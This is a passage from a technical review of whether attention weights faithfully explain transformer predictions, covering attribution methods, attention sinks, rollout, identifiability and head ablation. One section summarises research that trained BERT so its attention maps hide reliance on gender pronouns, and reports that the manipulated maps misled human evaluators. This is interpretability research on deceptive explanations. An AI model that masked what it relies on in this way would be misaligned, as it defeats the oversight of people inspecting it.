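The original weights helped more than those the simpler network learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse, except on anaemia, where they were closer to the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention weights learned in ordinary training reflect something meaningful about how words relate to the prediction.

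This is good evidence that the original weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. A recurrent network can move the information in "waste" to the hidden state of a neighbouring word and then attend to the neighbour. A high weight on that neighbour would correctly describe how the network works but be useless to a network that receives each word separately. The adversary's weights could therefore describe the adversary faithfully despite their poor scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone who expects attention to give one true account of a model's reasoning.

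### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, also changed attention through training, but specifically to make a model give little attention to chosen words that it needed for its task. If these words receive a total attention weight of a, training adds a penalty of −λ log(1 − a). With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when the words receive half the attention and 4.6 when they receive 99%.

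The first task was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr." would help identify the profession. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with the correct answers taken from the pronouns. The third paired a film review with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review counted as forbidden text. The fourth was to predict admission to a graduate programme from a reference letter, with the student's rank and percentile as the forbidden words.

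The study is especially relevant here because it included BERT. The table gives results for attention from the classification token, averaged over heads.

| Task | Accuracy without the chosen words | Accuracy, ordinary training | Attention to the chosen words, ordinary training | Accuracy with the penalty | Attention with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
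| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Film review | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.6% | under 0.001% |
| Reference letter | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 75.2% | under 0.01% |

A model that isn't given the pronouns predicts gender correctly 72.8% of the time, so one that scores 99.9% must be using them, however little attention it gives them. Checking each head separately would not have revealed this use. When Pruthi and colleagues penalised the highest attention weight in any head instead of the average across heads, the results were much the same.

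Reducing attention to particular words sometimes worsened performance. On the film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%. In English-to-German translation, reducing the attention to matching words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 20.6. With equal attention weights, the score was 18.5.

Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which models compensated for small attention weights on the forbidden words. The BiLSTM passed information to neighbouring words before the attention step. It still predicted gender correctly more than 99% of the time after the researchers set the weights on all pronouns to zero. A simpler model that could not pass information between words made the vectors of the forbidden words larger, so that a small weight still had an effect. In the translation-like tasks, models that differed only in their random seed used different workarounds.

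Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heat maps from the occupation models. With the original attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought gender had influenced none, although the models were about equally accurate. They rated the original maps 3.00 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the manipulated maps 2.67. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial maps scored 1.00, because they often put all the attention on one uninformative word. Three students are too few to estimate how often manipulated maps would deceive people.

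The models produced these attention weights in normal operation, so Jain and Wallace's critics could not object that the weights were detached from the model. The experiment shows that a model can rely heavily on words that receive almost no attention weight. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training, which lacks the penalty used in the experiment.

### The case for input-attribution methods

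*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) questioned the purpose of the dispute. Most participants wanted to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, which is what input-attribution methods (also called saliency methods) are designed to show. These methods follow the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step, when the vectors may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients directly.

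Bastings and Filippova described three families of methods for explaining predictions. Occlusion methods, such as leave-one-out, remove a word and measure the effect. Propagation methods start from the output and divide its score among the inputs, one layer at a time. Gradient methods use the model's response to small changes in the input. For gradient methods, Bastings and Filippova distinguished sensitivity from saliency. If a model computes 5a + 2b, and a is 0 while b is 4, the output is more sensitive to a. But a contributes nothing to the result and b contributes 8, so b is more salient. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

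These methods have weaknesses too. Removing words can create text unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may change because the input is strange. Some gradient methods give unreliable results, and a list of word scores cannot show how words interact. Bastings and Filippova limited their conclusion to developers who want to know which inputs mattered. They considered it reasonable to study what attention does inside a model, which is closer to the aim of a paired-model comparison.

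In their 2022 survey, Bibal and colleagues wrote that attention would be a convenient explanation because the model already learns it to perform better, so no further tool would be needed. They also reported that whether attention explains predictions depends on the task. When a recurrent model classifies a single text, changing the attention weights often has little effect on the prediction. In translation, or when a model compares two texts, changing the weights does much more damage, and the weights agree better with other measures. The early experiments mostly used classification tasks, so they were unfavourable to attention.

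The survey also raises a problem for the agreement test, which both sides had accepted. *Order in the Court* (2021) compared attention with several attribution methods on a recurrent network and a small transformer, and found only slight agreement among all the methods, including those that did not use attention. If established methods give different results from one another, a mismatch between attention and any one of them is weak evidence against attention.

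### Tests on transformers and large language models

Engineers still widely use attention maps to debug transformers, as Mondal and Jagtap (2026) note in *In Transformer We Trust?*. Attention rollout, a common way to combine the layers, multiplies their attention matrices to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout and three attribution methods with leave-one-out, using BERT models that judge sentiment. The table gives the average correlation.

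| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP (propagation) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP (propagation) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Rollout had almost no relation to leave-one-out, but the same was true of integrated gradients, one of the alternatives Bastings and Filippova had suggested. The best method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as fixed and traces the output's score back through the value vectors.

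You and colleagues also removed tokens in order of importance, starting from either the most or the least important, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A good ranking should produce a large gap. On IMDB, the gap was 1.47 for rollout, −0.72 for integrated gradients and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Leave-one-out, the reference standard in the other test, scored only 3.14, so a low correlation with it does not settle whether a method is faithful.

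In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used random selection as the baseline for larger models. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, deleted the rest and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of random selections that the method beat, so 50% is chance. They averaged the attention scores over all heads and layers.

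| Task | Attention, range over models | Gradient, range over models | Models where attention did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST-2) | 45–68% | 41–56% | 7 of 7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 44–95% | 43–91% | 6 of 7 |
| Inference between sentences (e-SNLI) | 64–86% | 30–97% | 6 of 7 |
| News topics (AG News) | 48–71% | 39–61% | 6 of 7 |

Attention fell below chance in 4 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the gradient in 14. On these figures, attention is usually better than both guessing and this gradient method. Serrano and Smith found the reverse for most recurrent models. The researchers write that the gradient did better on topic classification, but with deletion this was true for only one of the seven models.

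The result also depends on what happens to the other tokens. In a second version of the test, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with text from other examples instead of deleting them. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient's hardly changed. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, attention's win rate was 77% either way. The wording of the prompt also affected the result, with attention's win rate for GPT-2 on SST-2 ranging from 43% to 73% across five versions of the instructions. A single faithfulness score for attention therefore means little without the details of the test.

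Basu and Chakraborty also checked whether win rates were higher when the selected words matched those that people had marked as important. They found practically no correlation in three models. In tests on individual texts, BERT's attention did significantly better than random selection for 33% of the film reviews and for none of the texts in the other four collections.

Attention can also fail to distinguish a model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a language model instructed not to use a certain word. It took the measurements at the moment of decision, in the cases where most failures occurred, and averaged them over heads and layers. The word's mention in the instruction received a weight of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it did not. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases.

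### Single predictions and the effects of training

The dispute is about whether attention weights explain individual predictions, but paired-model comparisons are used to support a different kind of claim. Ponkshe and colleagues claimed that training with marked headings had changed how a model treats headings in general, which could be true even if attention weights did not explain any single prediction. The existence of alternative weights does not count against this claim either, because a paired comparison uses the weights that the two trained models actually produce.

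Wiegreffe and Pinter's results on random seeds do apply to paired comparisons, and are a further reason to repeat the training runs.

The dispute matters most when a researcher concludes from attention scores that a model uses headings. Pruthi and colleagues reduced BERT's attention to pronouns from 80.8% to almost nothing without reducing its reliance on them. If attention can fall that far while the model uses the words just as much, a 20% rise in attention to headings is not evidence that a model uses them more.

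Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights could also be adapted to StructFormer. A researcher could make the model spread its attention evenly over headings and other tokens, then measure how well it predicts hidden words. If its predictions barely changed, the 20% increase would be in weights that have little effect on the output.

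## What an attention weight leaves out

StructFormer's 20% increase may lie in weights that have little effect on the output. A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a short vector adds little. Some tokens get weight only because the softmax makes the weights sum to one. In later layers, the vector at a heading's position also holds information from other tokens. In a long text, many different sets of weights give exactly the same output.

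### The length of the vector behind the weight

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for token i as a sum over all tokens j:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the layer's output matrix has transformed it. They proposed measuring each token's contribution by the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), which depends on both the weight and the transformed vector. The table gives an invented example.

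| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length of vector | Weight × vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.6 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 |
| prices | 0.1 | (4, 0) | 4.0 | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |
| rose | 0.3 | (0, −1) | 1.0 | (0, −0.30) | 0.30 |

The heading "Results" has six times the weight of "prices" but contributes less. Length also doesn't show whether contributions cancel each other. In the second entry, the −0.30 from "rose" more than offsets the heading's 0.24.

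Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. On average across heads, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token, which BERT's input format places after each passage, the correlation was −0.69. BERT gave this token large weights, but its vector tended to be shortest where the weight was largest, so the token contributed little.

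Common words also had shorter vectors. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between rarity and attention weight. BERT apparently limits the influence of common words by shortening their vectors rather than by lowering their attention weights. Words such as "Introduction" and "Results" are common in scientific papers, so a model trained on papers might give them short vectors too. Their attention weights would then overstate their influence.

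The researchers used attention in a German-to-English translation system to match words in the two languages, and compared the matches with human annotation. When they matched using the word the system had just received, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with the lengths of contributions. When they used the word it was about to produce, the rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. Length gave lower error rates in both cases, but it did not reliably identify the best layer. In the second case, the layer with the largest average contributions had an error rate of 83.0%.

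The head's output is also only part of what the next layer receives. Kobayashi's 2021 follow-up also analysed the residual connection, which carries a token's existing vector past the attention step, and the normalisation that rescales the result. It found that mixing between tokens affects a model's internal vectors less than researchers had assumed.

If one model puts 20% more weight on headings than another but its heading vectors are 17% shorter, headings contribute about the same amount in both, since 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1. The weights could also be equal while one model's heading vectors are twice as long. In StructFormer, a global heading uses a separate value matrix when it attends to the text, so even an equal weight from heading to keyword could carry a different amount of content in the two models.

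### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink. Clark and colleagues used passages of up to 128 tokens, most close to that length, each with two separators. If attention were spread evenly, the separators would receive about 1/64 of the total. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half.

One possible explanation was that separators collect information about a passage for other heads to read. If so, they would have to attend widely across the passage, but more than 90% of their attention went to themselves and each other. Clark and colleagues thought it more likely that attending to a separator is a "no-op", something a head does when its usual function does not apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the weight on separators also had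 very little effect on BERT's prediction error. This account fits the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues later found.

The pattern varies with the kind of input. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to BERT's separator and classification tokens when the input was computer code.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, attributed sinks to the softmax. Suppose a head finds nothing relevant and gives each of three tokens a raw score of −5. The softmax still gives each a weight of 1/3. A token with a high raw score and little content gives the head somewhere harmless to put this attention. One proposed alternative adds 1 to the total by which the softmax divides:

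weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ e^(xⱼ))

With this formula, each of the three tokens would have a weight of about 0.007, and the head would add almost nothing.

In next-word models, sinks usually form at the start of the text. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 in memory. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it fell to 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered more than their meaning. They suggested that early tokens become sinks because nearly every later token can attend to them.

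They also trained two models with 160 million parameters in the same way, except that one had an extra learned token at the start of every text. The two scored similarly on standard tests, for example 45.2% and 45.6% on a set of easy science questions, but their attention maps looked very different. The model with the extra token attended heavily to it in every layer, while the other attended to nearby words in its lower layers and to the first tokens in its deeper ones. Someone who saw only the maps might conclude that the models had learned different things about text.

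### How training choices move attention into sinks

Gu, Pang and colleagues trained many small models to find out what produces attention sinks (*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, 2024). They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on one token exceeded 0.3. The table shows some of their results, with the models' error on new text in the last column.

| Training | Where the sink could form | Heads with a sink | Error |
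|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | First token | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Twice the learning rate | First token | 32.2% | 3.70 |
| A quarter of the learning rate, four times as many steps | First token | 6.3% | 3.67 |
| Extra key with a value of zero | The extra key | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1 | First token | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The extra key shows the difference between weight and contribution most clearly. In nearly three quarters of the heads, it received more than 30% of the attention on average but added nothing to the output because its value was zero. The learning rate also matters for paired comparisons, because changing it raised the share of heads with a sink from 6.3% to 32.2% between two models that predicted text almost equally well.

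Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by putting the same token in the second position of every training sequence. That token became the sink in 69.0% of heads, and the first token was the sink in none. Putting the token in the third position gave a similar result. A model whose training texts all have the same structural marker near the start could plausibly develop a sink there, whatever the marker means.

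*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful. Repeated attention makes the vectors of different tokens more alike, and a head that attends to a sink leaves those vectors mostly unchanged. The researchers changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect on the other tokens' vectors. The change spread further when they removed the start-of-text token, the model's usual sink.

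They also examined a head that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. This account is compatible with the success of sigmoid attention, since a head whose weights can all be close to zero can avoid mixing without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues trained models with 120 million parameters on sequences that joined several documents together. They varied whether a token could attend to earlier documents and whether a start marker was present.

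| A token can attend to | Start marker | Heads with a sink on the first token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents and its own | None | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Its own document | None | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Its own document | Before every document | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Its own document and the marker | Fixed at the start of the sequence | 90.6% | 2.67 |

The last three models predicted text equally well, but the share of heads with a sink ranged from 28% to 91%. The models differed only in the attention mask and the marker, both of which a structural signal often changes. Removing the fixed marker at test time eliminated the sink but raised the error from 2.67 to 7.78. A model's predictions can therefore depend heavily on a token that has no useful content.

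*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* found that about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B goes to sinks. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that sinks are concentrated in specialised heads, in highly redundant parts of the network. An average over all heads, which the StructFormer figure may be, can therefore include many heads that contribute little.

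Gated attention, a newer design, adds learned controls on how much information passes through. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that this can suppress sinks but requires extra parameters. If only one of two models has gates, their attention to headings could differ for that reason alone.

### Whether headings act as sinks

Headings could be attention sinks for several reasons. A title is at the start of a document, and in the analysis of Mistral-7B, the first few dozen tokens served as "anchors", which take up attention without supplying content the current token needs. Section headings often repeat the same words from paper to paper and are next to line breaks.

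Frequent tokens and delimiters are common sinks. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found sinks on language tags and punctuation in a translation model. Position did not determine which tokens became sinks, and punctuation received more attention the more often it appeared in the training text. *One Token Is Enough* reports that in models that generate text by filling in gaps over several steps, sinks can move and are often on mask symbols or white space. The sink token again had the shortest value vector.

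StructFormer's headings had another such property, because every token could attend to them. Xiao and colleagues attributed first tokens becoming sinks to this kind of visibility. No token in the plain Longformer was as visible, and Gu and colleagues found that a small attention window prevents sinks from forming. StructFormer could therefore have put spare attention on its headings, while the plain model had no equally convenient place for it. These findings about visibility and windows come from next-word models and might not carry over fully to models that read in both directions.

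Nobody seems to have measured whether headings act as sinks. The closest evidence comes from *Think in Sentences* (2026), which describes models trained with a special delimiter token between sentences. On mathematics problems, the last token of each sentence attended much more to this delimiter than to other tokens on average, and also more than to full stops and line breaks. The paper concludes that the model had learned to treat the delimiter as a more reliable "signpost" for separating units of thought. That may be right, but a sink would also receive high attention. Measuring the length of the delimiter's value vectors would help to distinguish a signpost from a sink.

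Delimiters can also change the attention to other words. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B had to look up a word in a small dictionary in its prompt. Separating the examples with a line break instead of a space raised attention to the correct entry by 25%, and the choice of delimiter strongly affected performance. This increase is larger than StructFormer's and came from changing one character in the prompt, without further training.

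Sinks can also hide a difference. Suppose one model puts 60% of its attention on sinks and 4% on a heading, and another puts 80% on sinks and 3% on the heading. The heading's weight is lower in the second model, but its share of the remaining attention is higher, at 15% rather than 10%. If the heading is the sink, excluding sinks from the average would remove the tokens the researcher wanted to study.

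### Information that passes through other tokens

Tokens exchange information in every layer, so a high weight on the word "prices" in a later layer may bring in information about the heading above it. A high weight on the heading may likewise bring in information about the paragraph.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. Both average the weights over heads and then allow for the residual connection. If W is a layer's matrix of attention weights and I is the identity matrix, which connects each token only to itself, the adjusted matrix is

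A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices of all the layers, from last to first. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains this as a sum over paths, where the strength of each path is the product of the weights along it. Suppose a model has two layers. In the second layer, "rose" gives a weight of 0.1 to the heading "Results", 0.8 to "prices" and 0.1 to itself. In the first layer, "prices" gives the heading 0.8, "rose" gives it 0.1, and the heading attends only to itself. The table follows each path from "rose" back to the heading, using the adjusted weights.

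| Path from "rose" to the heading | Second layer | First layer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the heading's own position | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| Through "prices" | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Through "rose" | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| Total | | | 0.238 |

Rollout therefore gives the heading about 24% of the influence on "rose", although its weight in the last layer was 10%. Two thirds of that influence passes through "prices".

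Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from one point to another. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In this example, the three paths can carry 0.05, 0.40 and 0.05, so the flow to the heading is 0.50. The flow to "prices" is 0.45 if "prices" gave itself a first-layer weight of 0.2 and "rose" gave it 0.1. Flow values are not shares of influence, because they can sum to more than 1. They also tend to spread importance over a group of tokens.

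Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word symbol and recorded the change in the prediction. The table gives the average rank correlation between this measure of importance and attention from the classification token.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
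|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw weights were a good guide only in the first layer. Rollout and flow improved with depth and did much better than raw weights in the last layer. Their advantage was far smaller in DistilBERT, a ready-made model, on 100 examples of sentiment classification, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In later tests on BERT by You and colleagues, rollout had almost no relation to leave-one-out, which also suggests that the first result does not generalise well.

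*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the evaluation for not using benchmarks whose measure of relevance is independent of BERT, and for comparing the methods only with raw attention. It also left flow out of its own experiments because the method is very slow. The computation flow needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling a document's length multiplies it by 16. This makes flow a poor fit for research on long documents.

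Rollout also has the problems described above. It ignores value vectors, so it counts a sink with a weight of 0.6 as a major source of information even if the sink's value vector is nearly zero. It also weights attention and the residual connection equally in every layer, and the later finding that mixing has a limited effect makes this equal weighting doubtful. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens in next-word models, because more positions can attend to them. Titles and first headings would score highly for that reason alone unless a researcher corrected for it.

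After one layer of mixing, StructFormer's headings can hold information from the whole text, but the plain Longformer's cannot. In the next layer, StructFormer may therefore give a heading more weight because a summary of the document stored at that position is useful, not because the heading's words are. The plain model can also use a heading's content while giving the heading little weight. If an early layer copies that content to the first word of the section, later tokens can get it from there.

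### Different weights with the same output

Even within one head, different attention weights may produce the same output. The critics in the 2019 dispute searched for alternative weights that preserved a classifier's prediction. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studies a similar problem inside a transformer's heads, where the problem follows from linear algebra.

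Suppose a token can attend to n tokens whose value vectors have d entries each. Let T be the matrix with these vectors as its rows, and α the row of n weights. The head's output is αT. Adding a row of changes δ to the weights leaves the output the same if

δT = 0

This is a set of d equations with n unknowns. The number of independent solutions is n minus the rank of T, and the rank cannot exceed d (*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, 2021). The changes must also sum to 0 so that the new weights still sum to 1, which adds one equation. A non-zero solution therefore always exists if n is greater than d + 1 (*On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, 2024). Softmax weights are all above zero, so adding a small enough multiple of this solution cannot make any of them negative.

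The value vectors in each head of BERT's smaller version have 64 entries. For a text of 512 tokens, there are therefore at least 512 − 65 = 447 independent ways to change the attention weights without changing the head's output. For the 257 tokens in the plain Longformer's window, there are at least 192.

In a small example, four tokens have value vectors with two entries each: (1, 0) for "Results", (0, 1) for "prices", (1, 1) for "rose" and (0, 0) for the full stop. All four rows of weights in the table give the same output, (0.6, 0.5).

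| Weights | Results | prices | rose | Full stop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Alternative | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Effective attention | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Effective attention with the sum kept at 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |

The heading has the highest weight in the first row and half that weight in the second, but the next layer would receive the same vector in both cases. Effective attention, which Brunner and colleagues introduced, removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. It reduces the first two rows to the third, where the full stop has a weight of 0, as expected from its empty value vector.

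Brunner and colleagues applied this method to Clark and colleagues' analysis of BERT's separator and found that most of the raw attention was in the part that has no effect. The evidence from vector lengths, which comes from a different calculation, agrees with this result.

Effective weights are harder to interpret as shares because they may not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes a version whose weights do sum to 1, shown in the last row of the table. In this example, that version gives the full stop a weight of 0.20 even though the full stop's value vector is zero, so it would be a poor way to remove sinks.

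Kobayashi and colleagues noted that the usefulness of effective attention depends on the length of the text. If a text has no more tokens than the value vectors have entries, there may be nothing for it to remove, even when some vectors are very short. Their own measure does not have this limitation. Effective attention also reflects only whether weights cancel, not how long the vectors are.

In practice, the weights can also vary less freely than the algebra implies. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* counts an alternative set of weights only if the head could produce it from its queries and keys, which rules out some solutions to δT = 0. Wiegreffe and Pinter similarly objected to weights that no trained model had produced.

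Different attention weights can produce the same output, so in a paired comparison some or all of a 20% difference in weights may have no effect beyond the softmax. Two heads with identical raw weights can also have different effective weights, because each model has its own value vectors, and a comparison of raw attention would miss that difference. The number of possible weightings for a given output depends on the length of the test text. In a 50-token passage, a head whose output vector has 64 entries may have only one possible set of weights for its output, but in a full paper it has many.

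## Removing or adding attention patterns: ablation and training experiments

Since very different attention weights can give the same output, researchers have to change a pattern to find out whether it matters. Some remove heads or connections from a trained model, which tests what the model relies on. Others weaken or strengthen a pattern during training, which tests whether the model needed it to learn.

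### Removing heads from a trained model

The simplest ablation multiplies a head's output by zero and tests the model again. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this with an English-to-French translation model and with a BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The full translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Of the 96 heads that process the English text, only eight changed the score significantly when removed alone, and four of those removals improved it.

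They also removed all but the best head in a layer. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point. In the translation model, most layers also worked with a single head, but leaving only one head in the last layer of attention from the French text to the English lowered the score by 13.6 points.

Michel and colleagues removed heads from across the whole model together, starting with those that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, so it would be wrong to conclude that most heads do nothing. They described a head that can be removed safely as "redundant given the rest of the model".

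Suppose two attention heads both pass a heading's content to the text below it, and a model answers 90% of questions correctly with both heads or either one, but 60% with neither. Removing one head at a time gives each an importance of zero, although removing both lowers accuracy by 30 points. Similarly, StructFormer could depend on headings even if removing any one of its heading heads did no harm.

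*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) found that, in a simplified mathematical model, about one head per hidden feature of the data had to remain and the others could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) describes evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on the other heads.

The effect of removing heads also changes during training. In a smaller German-to-English model, Michel and colleagues found that during the first two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of which ones they were. From the tenth pass onwards, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score. Two models at different stages of training could therefore respond differently to the same ablation, even if they treat headings the same way.

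### Pruning while training continues

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, let training decide which heads to remove. They took a trained translation model, gave each of the 48 heads that read the source text a gate, and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

loss = translation error + λ × expected number of open gates

A larger λ closes more gates. The researchers froze the part of the model that generates the translation so that it could not take over the functions of the pruned heads.

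In English-to-Russian translation, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four were enough to stay within 0.25. The heads that remained longest mostly attended to neighbouring words or to words in a particular grammatical relation. This is better evidence that such heads are useful than their match with annotated grammar, because the model kept them when it was limited to a few heads.

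However, as the number of heads fell, some of the surviving heads that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows which functions the model retains with fewer heads, but not necessarily what each head did before.

Voita and colleagues also pruned heads from all three kinds of attention in the model, then trained new models from random weights with as many heads in each layer as the pruned ones. The full English-to-Russian model, with 144 heads, scored 29.6. With 36 heads, the pruned model scored 29.06 and the newly trained one 28.56. Heads that can be removed from a trained model with little loss may therefore still have helped it learn, which ablation after training cannot detect.

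### Blocking attention between chosen tokens

Removing a head cuts all of its connections, including those unrelated to headings. Attention knockout is more selective because it blocks attention only between two chosen positions in chosen layers. A severe drop in performance suggests that the model needed information that travelled along that route. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used this method to study how models complete statements of fact. It found that information about the subject of the statement moved directly to the last position in particular layers, after information from the other words had done so.

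Researchers block a connection by setting its raw score to minus infinity, as an attention mask does. The softmax then redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) notes. In the earlier example of the heading "Results" followed by "prices rose", blocking the heading raises the weight that "rose" gives to "prices" from 0.245 to 0.731, and the weight it gives to itself from 0.090 to 0.269. If the output changes, the cause could be the missing heading or the extra weight on the other tokens.

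Blocking other connections for comparison helps to separate these explanations. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* blocks attention to a cultural item from the identity associated with it, then from an unrelated identity. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks several other kinds of connection in the same layers. For headings, a good comparison would block attention from a paragraph to its own heading, then to another section's heading that had received similar weight.

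Blocking attention in a single layer is often not enough, because the information can still travel through another token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) therefore blocks the last two layers together, and *Deneb-Vritra* blocks four consecutive layers or all of them. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that the measured effect depends on the prompt and on which group of layers is blocked.

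The same study divides the change in the log-probability of the right answer by the size of the original value, and points out that this makes models difficult to compare. If one model starts at −0.5 and another at −2, a fall of 0.1 counts as 20% for the first and 5% for the second. In a comparison of StructFormer with the plain model, the better predictor could therefore appear to depend more on headings simply because its log-probability started closer to zero. Reporting the absolute changes as well would reveal this.

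### Copying activations between two runs

Knockout can show that a route matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching addresses this by running the model on two texts and copying an internal vector from one run into the other. For example, a researcher could place the same paragraph under the heading "Methods" in one text and "Results" in the other, and ask the model which section the paragraph belongs to. If copying one attention head's output from the "Results" run into the "Methods" run changes the answer to "Results", that output carries information that distinguishes the two headings.

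This would not prove that the head attended to the heading, since an earlier layer could have copied the heading's content to another token. To test the attention pattern itself, the researcher could copy only the head's attention weights and leave its value vectors unchanged. The two texts also have to line up token by token, which is easy for single-word headings but harder for documents with different sections.

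### Compensation and unnatural activations

These interventions can make an attention head look more or less important than it is. In their survey *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) note that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head, which makes the head look unimportant. This may explain why GPT-2 still favoured the true subject in Timkey and Linzen's experiment.

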